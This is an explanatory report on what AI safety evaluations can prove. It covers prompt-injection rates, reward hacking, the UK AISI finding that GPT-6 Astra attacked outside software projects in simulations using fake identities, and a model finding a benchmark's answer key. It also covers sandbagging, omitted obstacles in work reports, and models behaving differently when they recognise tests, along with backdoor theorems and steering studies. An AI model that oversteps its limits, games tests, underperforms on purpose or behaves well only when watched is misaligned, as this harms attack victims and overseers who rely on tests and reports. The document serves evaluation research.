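|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 8.5% | 13 models in the Arena | 1 | Human competitors; the agent's reply also had to meet conditions such as hiding the attack | Dziemian |
| 17.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat |
| 78.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat |
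| 31.5% | A later Anthropic browser agent | 1 | Adaptive attacker, 129 browser environments, no safeguards | VentureBeat |

The Arena's rates are low partly because an attack could fail if it left obvious signs in the agent's reply, even when the agent did something harmful. A judge who looked only at the harmful action would have counted that attack as a success. In its article on the browser agent, VentureBeat warns against comparing the 31.5% with a published robustness score of 0.963. That score implies a failure rate of only 3.7%, but it came from known attacks on one kind of system.

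In *Proprietary Problems*, a report by the network and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested the same closed models with single-prompt attacks and with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. A buyer who knew only the single-prompt results could pick a model that resists attacks less well in a longer conversation.

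### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Running the same test on every company's models removes some of these problems. Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including tests for prompt injection, ideological bias and reward hacking, the kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives some of the results.

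GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. One failure in 25 single runs would be 4%, so 0.8% implies repeated runs or partial marks. The gap between Astra and Gemini is too large to dismiss as noise, but the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is harder to interpret because 25 scenarios can't cover many kinds of loophole, even when repeated.

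For prompt injection, the tracker gives the chance that a model is compromised within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest chance, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% in 15 would correspond to about 17% per attack, almost the same as Opus 4.6's 17.8% on a graphical interface. The attacks and settings differ, so this doesn't mean the two models are equally vulnerable, but it shows how much the number of attacks allowed can raise the compromise rate.

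Different Google models are at the top of one list and the bottom of the other. An average over all 17 benchmarks would hide this. A company that wants an agent to read emails from strangers should care much more about prompt injection than about ideological bias.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. Its tracker is more independent than a system card, but Gray Swan has customers and partners among the companies it ranks. It tested Astra with OpenAI and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

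### AI investigators and simulated worlds

Unlike jailbreak tests, propensity tests check whether a model misbehaves when no one is trying to make it do so. Such behaviour may appear only after dozens of steps. In an automated audit, one AI model simulates the surroundings of the model under test, such as the user, websites and the output of software tools. An AI grader then scores the transcript. Anthropic uses long simulated interactions because they are likely to catch behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary testing with real users.

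UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra would attack out-of-bounds targets during cyber evaluations, as AI systems had recently done to real targets. The institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so no action reached a real system. It also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt when nothing stopped it.

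UK AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), the model completed a full attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which faced fewer tests, completed none. Astra typically wrote malicious code for a project outside the task and created fake identities to submit it.

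A single question would hardly have revealed how Astra handled permission to attack. Astra often asked for permission first, and the simulation always sent the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it.

AISI then stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If AISI chose the ten scenarios using those same 50 runs, luck could explain a little of the drop, but surely not most of it. Unclear instructions therefore account for much of the behaviour, but not for the four attacks Astra carried out under the clearer ones.

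OpenAI compared the same two models in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In AISI's test, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. The two findings are compatible because ordinary coding work offers few opportunities to attack someone else's project. But OpenAI's general statement that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol should specify the setting.

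Anthropic also reports that its automated assessment found a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. This rate depends on which scenarios the testers included. Anthropic acknowledges that designing scenarios involves an enormous number of choices and that no single team can explore them all.

### Who grades the transcripts?

Nobody can read 54,000 long transcripts carefully, so testers use AI graders. Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 transcripts. A grader that catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones will flag about 29. The reported rate will be nearly three times the true one, and about two thirds of the flagged transcripts will contain no misbehavior. With this grader, even a model that never misbehaved would score 2%. Small grading errors could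 therefore substantially change scores as low as the 0.8% and 4.1% of the leading models on Gray Swan's tracker.

Missed failures are worse for safety than false alarms. A grader can miss a harmful act that looks like routine work, or accept the model's own account of what it did. According to OpenAI's November card, as quoted on thezvi, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A grader that reads only the final report would miss such an omission, so it also needs the record of the model's actions.

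A grader from the same family as the model under test may share its training data and therefore its blind spots, so it may accept the same faulty justifications. It might also favour text that resembles its own, which could unintentionally help one company's models in a comparison between companies.

The best check on an AI grader is to have people label a sample of transcripts without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to include transcripts that the grader passed, because reading only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not the misbehaviour it missed. Testers can also add transcripts with known misbehaviour to see whether the grader flags them, or have another company's model grade the same set and then read the transcripts on which the two graders disagree. Agreement between two AI graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models from different companies can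 make the same mistake.

Companies can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models, which exposed each model to scenarios its own developer had not written.

Human checks don't help much if the category is vague. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its section on "metagaming", which means reasoning by a model about how someone will grade or monitor it. The new version separates this from "oversight gaming", where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. To reduce confusion, OpenAI added examples of both and removed a chart comparing models. A grader that treated the two as one category would count more cases in the same transcripts.

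### When the red team finds nothing

A failed search is good evidence only if the searchers would probably have found the problem. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a universal jailbreak. If a team would find an existing one 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 17%. With a team that would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. (How far repeated clean trials can limit a failure rate is a separate statistical problem.)

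Nobody knows what share of a model's weaknesses a red team finds. The best available clues are the team's time, skill and access. The AISI team that tested OpenAI's biology safeguards had experts in both relevant fields and could examine the protections separately, so its failure to break them would have been much stronger evidence that they worked than the same failure by customers with ordinary accounts. A developer could partly measure this share by planting a weakness and checking whether the team finds it, although a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

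Attackers have more time than testers. VentureBeat describes a one-week bug bounty in which Anthropic invited people to break a model live, but a released model faces attackers for months, and they can share what they learn. iAfrica reports that safeguards also weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's chemical and biological tests. A short search is therefore most likely to miss the failures that take persistence to produce.

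Red-teaming can also miss failures if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. AISI gives this as the main limitation of its Astra result. After publication, OpenAI added a similar warning to its alignment section, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Several teams are better than one, partly because their results can disagree. On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor at the High level and slightly better at the stricter Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed results. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the results. These were tests of capability rather than searches for jailbreaks, but in either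 case a developer that hires only one team has no disagreement to investigate.

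## What can a clean black-box result prove?

A test result is clean when the dangerous behaviour never appears, and it proves less than a bad result does. If a model produces a working exploit even once, and the testers can rule out cheating and scoring errors, then the model is able to produce working exploits. After a hundred failures, the testers know only that it failed with these prompts, these tools and this budget, and someone else may still get it to succeed.

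Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the difference as odds. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate, a reproducible harmful output multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100. When the behaviour is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, because a model with the ability would probably have passed too. It is more useful to ask how often the behaviour could still occur after a clean result.

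### Zero failures in n trials

If every trial independently has probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For any other confidence level 1 − δ, the bound is about ln(1/δ)/n.

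A thousand clean trials therefore put the upper bound near 0.3%. Over ten million uses, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but a thousand trials are too few to show whether it is. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the acceptable rate falls. For ordinary software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion clean runs.

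The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. This table gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes a test with no failures. The first four rows use Kaur's figures, and the last follows from the same formula.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
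| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

If a harmful behaviour appears on only one input in a million, 100,000 random queries have about a 10% chance of triggering it at least once. Ten million uses would trigger it about ten times.

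Clean results are still useful evidence when failures are fairly common. Kaur compares a model that fails 1% of the time with one that fails half as often. A clean run on 520 prompts favours the safer model by almost 14 to 1. Even a run with one failure would favour it by about 7 to 1, because the worse model would typically fail about five times. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of the same length favours the safer model by only 1.3 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would still put the chance of having the worse model at 43%.

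A regulator could decide how many clean prompts to require based on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates the number for a case where releasing the worse model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and both models are equally likely at the start. The regulator would need 915 clean prompts if the worse model's failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

### Why the trials are rarely independent or representative

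All of this assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many prompts made from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. For groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts count as about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

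Red-teaming makes trials harder to count. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred. Even a published count can be ambiguous. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users need that number to know how often the model's responses to these prompts are harmful.

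The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs that the testers used. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for bombs. The benchmarks might be much closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle this. (Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company.)

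Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. Once somebody finds the one input in a million that works, they can reuse it and post it online. The failure rate on random queries is then a poor predictor of how much harm the model will do.

For tasks with several steps, the bound depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones in a task. It calculates how many further attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the answer is 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone separately. If the model keeps its progress, the answer is only 10.

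An agent that saves its files is probably closer to the second case. Both answers also assume that the model is never more likely to reach a milestone in real use than it was from the states the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this assumption.

### The February 2026 limits theorems

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, analyzes the gap between testing and real use mathematically. It considers an unsafe model with a hidden switch, *z*(x), which is 1 for certain inputs and 0 otherwise. When the switch is 0, the model's outputs are identical to a safe model's. The switch is 1 for at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of inputs in real use. *L* is the difference in average harm between the two settings of the switch, on a scale from 0 to 1.

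A passive tester draws *m* random test inputs and estimates how risky the model will be in use. For any method of estimation, the average error in the worse of the two cases (a safe model or an unsafe one) is at least:

(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

For example, suppose a switch is on for one test input in a million but for 10% of real inputs, where it always causes harm. The safe and unsafe models then differ by 10 percentage points. After 100,000 test queries, the average error is still at least 2.3 points, because the tester will probably never see the switch turn on. By the same arithmetic as before, seeing it with 95% probability takes about 3/ε queries, which here is 3 million. The theorem adds a second number, δ, for how often the switch is on in real use, and so makes precise how a behaviour can be rare in testing and common in use.

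Srivastava's own examples are ordinary, such as a self-driving car that developers tested mostly on dry roads and sold to someone in a snowy region. Such a model can fail without having a secret purpose, and a tester who thinks of snow can find the problem without looking inside the model. The passive theorem is therefore as much about the choice of test inputs as about black-box access.

An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. To remove this advantage, Srivastava scatters the harmful inputs with a random hash function, so that no answer gives a clue about where the next one is. The average error in the worst case is then at least:

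(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker than it may look because it contains ε rather than δ. With the same numbers, it is about 0.0000002. Harmful inputs scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the theorem shows that an adaptive tester can miss a one-in-a-million risk, but not that one can miss a 10% risk. Real weaknesses also tend to give clues, such as partial answers that red-teamers follow up.

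Srivastava uses cryptography to hide a large risk from an adaptive tester. The model contains a function *f* that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key, called a trapdoor. Each input to the model has two parts, *x* and π, both *n* bits long, and the model misbehaves only when *f*(π) = *x*. A random query has a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of meeting this condition, or less than one in 10<sup>30</sup> for *n* = 100. Someone with the key can meet it every time, so δ = 1. Any tester with realistic computing power does only negligibly better than guessing whether the model is safe.

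The proof assumes that standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions hold and that the tester cannot compute *f*. A tester who could compute *f*, for example by extracting it from the model's weights, could pick any π, calculate *f*(π), and trigger the behaviour at once.

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that the bounds do not imply typical trained models have such switches. The cryptographic case involves deliberate sabotage by a developer or somebody who tampered with the model. Ordinary training might still produce a cruder switch, for example in a model that recognises when it is being tested, but a cruder switch would leave more evidence for a tester to find. The theorems rule out a general guarantee from black-box tests, but a regulator cannot use them to estimate how likely a particular model is to have a hidden switch.

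### What the white-box result takes for granted

The white-box theorem is more optimistic. It gives the tester a probe that reads the hidden switch from the model's internals, with quality γ = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub> − 1. Here α<sub>0</sub> is the share of harmless contexts that the probe correctly leaves alone, and α<sub>1</sub> is the share of harmful ones that it correctly flags. To estimate the risk to within ε<sub>R</sub>, with a probability η of missing by more, Srivastava gives this as a sufficient sample size, for test inputs and for real ones:

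m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε<sub>R</sub>²)) ln(12/η)

For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both directions, an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 62,000 inputs of each kind. This number does not depend on how rare the switch is in testing, which is the theorem's main attraction.

But the tester must already know which internal state to look for and how often the probe gets it wrong. Learning this normally takes labelled examples of the harmful context, and anyone who can label them has already found the problem.

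The white-box tester also needs a sample of inputs from real use, which the black-box tester in the passive theorem does not get. If the black-box tester had the same inputs and could judge the outputs, it could reach the same accuracy by averaging the harm over about 740 of them. Much of the white-box advantage therefore comes from the better sample. A probe would add more where the outputs don't reveal the harm.

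The published proof also contains a mistake. Srivastava's formula for correcting the probe's errors is generally wrong unless the probe is perfect. For example, if a switch is on for 10% of real inputs, and always causes harm when on and never when off, the true risk is 10%. With the same 90% probe, the formula converges on about 1.2%, however many inputs the tester collects. Internal evidence could still reveal a state that doesn't show in outputs, but the stated sample size is unreliable.

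### The elicitation gap

More trials help only if the test could have revealed the ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers drew out of a model and what better methods could draw out. Confidence intervals do not account for this gap, because better prompts or tools change the success rate being estimated.

A model's score can vary widely with how much effort testers put into eliciting its abilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which scored 33% on a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, the model would have fallen below it with little elicitation and exceeded it with more.

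Researchers can study the problem by hiding a model's ability on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments on models trained to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Another experiment used circuit breaking, a safety method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. Prompting recovered the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered its ability to write code. A tester limited to prompts would have recorded that this model couldn't do the coding task.

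Even generous testing establishes only a minimum for what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers, but presents its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate strategies might do better. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation. This seems right for claims that a model can't do something, but a success proves the ability even if the testers describe their methods badly.

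Testers can roughly estimate the gap by running their procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the ability, and checking how often the procedure detects it. They also need to know how often the procedure flags acceptable models. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single clean campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a clean result would provide no evidence either way. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

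### The assumptions testers would have to state

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore depends on more than the test scores. For existing models, Barnett and Thiergart list three main assumptions that developers should justify to outside experts. They think these are easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model that acts on its own:

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
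|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps defensible if experts can find every route that attackers could; harder for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder, since the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the real one | Perhaps defensible if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how to defend, since the model may not need the skill that the proxy measures |
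| Testers have drawn out nearly all of the relevant ability | Perhaps defensible if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how to defend, since better methods may exist or the model may underperform on purpose |

The last assumption amounts to a prediction that later elicitation will not reveal much more. For misuse, a developer can support it by giving testers advantages that the public lacks, such as the ability to train the model further and access to a version without refusals. If these testers still cannot get dangerous help, a customer with a monitored account probably cannot either. This argument fails if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, because attackers can then use the same methods for years. It also weakens whenever better tools appear.

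Predictions about future models require further assumptions. Developers plan to watch for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet prove that the precursor must come first, or that the gap will be long enough to notice. If a company tests after every fourfold increase in training computation, and the dangerous ability follows the precursor after a twofold increase, both could appear between two tests. Developers must also monitor everything that improves their models, including data and algorithms, and use that information to make accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart consider the monitoring feasible but see no track record for the forecasts.

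### Forecasts with a safety margin

One reply is that decisions rarely need proof. A developer could estimate a range for the model's failure rate or ability, add a margin for better elicitation, and act if the top of the range crosses a threshold. It could then compare its forecasts with outcomes and widen the margin if they were too optimistic. This requires much less from a test than guaranteeing that no future method will succeed.

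Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show how this might work for rare failures. Their method uses information that a simple count of failures throws away. A model that refuses a question may still have a small probability of answering it, and some questions come much closer to a harmful answer than others. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure this probability *p* for every test question and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the share *S* of questions that exceed a given score falls in a regular way:

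log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer who prepared for ten times the forecast risk would therefore have been adequately prepared in at least 86% of these cases.

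In tests of the worst question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. That is a useful improvement, but underestimates are still common enough that the margin is necessary. The method also assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. Most of the experiments measured stand-ins for harm, such as the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence about making chlorine gas.

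Forecasts like these are good enough to support claims about frequent, tolerable failures among ordinary users, such as the claim that a chatbot gives bad medical advice in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They can also support a claim that a model is well below a threshold, given a stated amount of elicitation. METR reached this conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because even the top of its estimated range was low.

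Clean black-box results are much weaker support for a claim that no jailbreak exists, or that no method could get a model to help build a pathogen, because a single success might cause a catastrophe, attackers adapt, and nobody knows how large the safety margin should be. Kaur wants developers to report when the failure rate in a category may be too low for any affordable test to measure, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

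## What happens when a model can tell it is being tested?

A test predicts a model's behavior in use only if the model behaves in much the same way in both settings. Frontier models can often tell testing from use, and some act differently when they do. Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because a model that is careful only during tests will keep passing them.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on the web research benchmark BrowseComp, noticed that the questions were oddly specific for a real user. It guessed that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) points out that the model got round the test with the same reasoning skill that the test was supposed to measure.

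### Recognition, silence and underperformance

Evaluation awareness is stated when the model writes, in its reasoning or answer, that someone may be testing it. It is unstated when the model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use but the model never mentions the difference in its text. Neither term implies consciousness. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that signs of a test have become one of the inputs that affect a model's behavior.

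Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and it is separate from recognising a test. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, as Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, though not in the usual way. A model could also sandbag without recognising a test, for instance by giving poor answers whenever virology comes up. An open refusal also lowers a score, but no one reading the transcript would mistake it for a lack of ability.

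### Reading, asking and probing

The easiest way to measure awareness is to have an AI grader search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Most published rates come from this method, and they are minimums because the grader can't count awareness that the model doesn't put in writing. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness partly for this reason. It adds that most of the graders belong to the same model family as the model they grade.

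Testers can also show a model some transcripts and ask which ones are tests. UK AISI did both with an early version of Opus 4.6 and two older models, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
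| Recognised a single interaction as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The rows below the top one suggest that the newest model is the best at recognising tests and the least likely to mention that it is being tested. The top row alone would give the impression that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. The 45.5% could partly reflect a greater readiness to answer "test" whatever the conversation, but the paired comparison avoids this problem because one of the two conversations is always real.

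Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the idea to it, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had the idea while it was working. Models may also be recognizing a test's format rather than its purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. They scored the models with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 beat chance. The researchers then separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions. The top score fell to 0.622, and one version of Google's Gemma 2, which had mostly learned what a benchmark looks like, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

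Probes read a model's activations while it works, so they avoid asking it a leading question. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models. For each model, the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But the correlation between probe scores and what the models wrote about being tested stayed below 0.19 in every case, about what a random direction in the activations would give. One reason may be that the models rarely mentioned being tested. At least 93.9% of answers showed no sign of awareness, which left little for a probe to predict.

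A probe that separates two sets of prompts may still fail to show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) checked this by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test and to leave the subject of testing out of its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of interpretability method, without giving any of them information about the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

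This result is discouraging, but the sign is an imperfect label because the retrained model may have recognised some tests without using it. In a set of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the original Qwen model wrote that it suspected an evaluation in 13.5% of runs, while the retrained model used the sign in only 0.2%. If a probe correctly detected recognition in unmarked runs, the scoring would have counted those detections as errors.

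The remaining method is to steer the model away from recognising a test and see whether it behaves differently. It's the only one of the four that addresses whether awareness affects the model's behaviour.

### The evidence since 2025

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that a model hides from people. The training reduced covert actions but also made the models reason more about their situation. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and rarer when they inserted thoughts about being evaluated. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models' awareness of being tested. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for all models. Donnelly and colleagues cite 2026 work in which adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated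 had at most small effects on open models' answers.

Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, murder or a frame-up, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model often wrote that it was in a test. All the scenarios were variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the other variants as tests too, and didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

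In January 2026, Apollo Research had a similar problem with Opus 4.6. It received one early version on 24 January and another on the 26th. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and in Anthropic's system card it warned readers not to treat the tests as evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. This was the right decision, since it would have been accurate but misleading for the card to say that outside experts had found nothing serious.

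UK AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model stated that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The two evaluators used different scenarios, so a rate of awareness reflects the test as well as the model. UK AISI did report a finding, but warned that awareness might have affected it.

Anthropic recorded Opus 4.6's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one that describes a simulated test and one that describes a conversation with a user. It then steered the model during automated audits by suppressing the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, about as strongly as it could without garbling the output. Suppressing one of four such differences made the model say less often that it was being tested, and led to what Anthropic calls a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour.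 With steering, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 does without it, but less than Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with misuse and following harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Rates of blackmail, framing people for crimes, research sabotage and helping to deceive users remained near zero. Those low rates are reassuring only if steering removed the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering had almost eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness remained fairly common.

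Later cards report further steering experiments. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, steering again increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Suppressing awareness raised deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, which is a more worrying kind of change.

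Stated awareness of being tested has not risen or fallen consistently across models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that it was higher in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview. Results from the testing tool Petri suggested the opposite, but Anthropic believed those results were wrong. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes significant awareness of being tested and reasoning about being graded, which the models do not always state. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 states such awareness much more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

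Anthropic has also looked for test awareness with a tool that translates activations into text. Vishwarupe and colleagues report signs of it in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This suggests that models are aware of being tested much more often than they say they are. But real coding sessions would have been a fairer comparison for these coding tasks than general chat.

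### Does steering remove a belief or a scruple?

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for its results on Opus 4.6. The first is that the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, so it may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than tests suggest. The second is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model identifies suspicious requests, including those from real criminals. In that case, steering would remove a safeguard that works in ordinary use, and the steered results would overstate the model's willingness to help with misuse.

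*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, November 2026) supports a version of the second explanation. The researchers looked for individual neurons, the smallest units in a model's calculations, whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity during the rest of the model's reasoning. Across the main experiments, stated awareness fell from a range of 12.6% to 51.8% to at most 1.4%, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

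In the open model QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell too, even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test. The loss of written remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, they recovered about half of the lost refusals, and test awareness stayed low. The same neurons therefore contribute to both test awareness and refusal, and suppressing them weakens refusal directly.

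If Claude models have a similar overlap, it would explain why steering Opus 4.6 increased its cooperation with misuse but not blackmail or deception, since refusal matters most when somebody asks for harmful help. Anthropic's control experiments don't rule this out. Anthropic also steered with random differences, such as the one between a train arriving and a train leaving, and found much smaller effects. This shows that disturbing the model isn't enough to cause the change, but because these differences are unrelated to refusal, it doesn't show whether weakening refusal would be. A better control would weaken refusal by the same amount without changing awareness. The overlap explains the rise in deception in Opus 4.7 less well, and QwQ-32B is much weaker than these Claude models, so the question remains open for frontier models.

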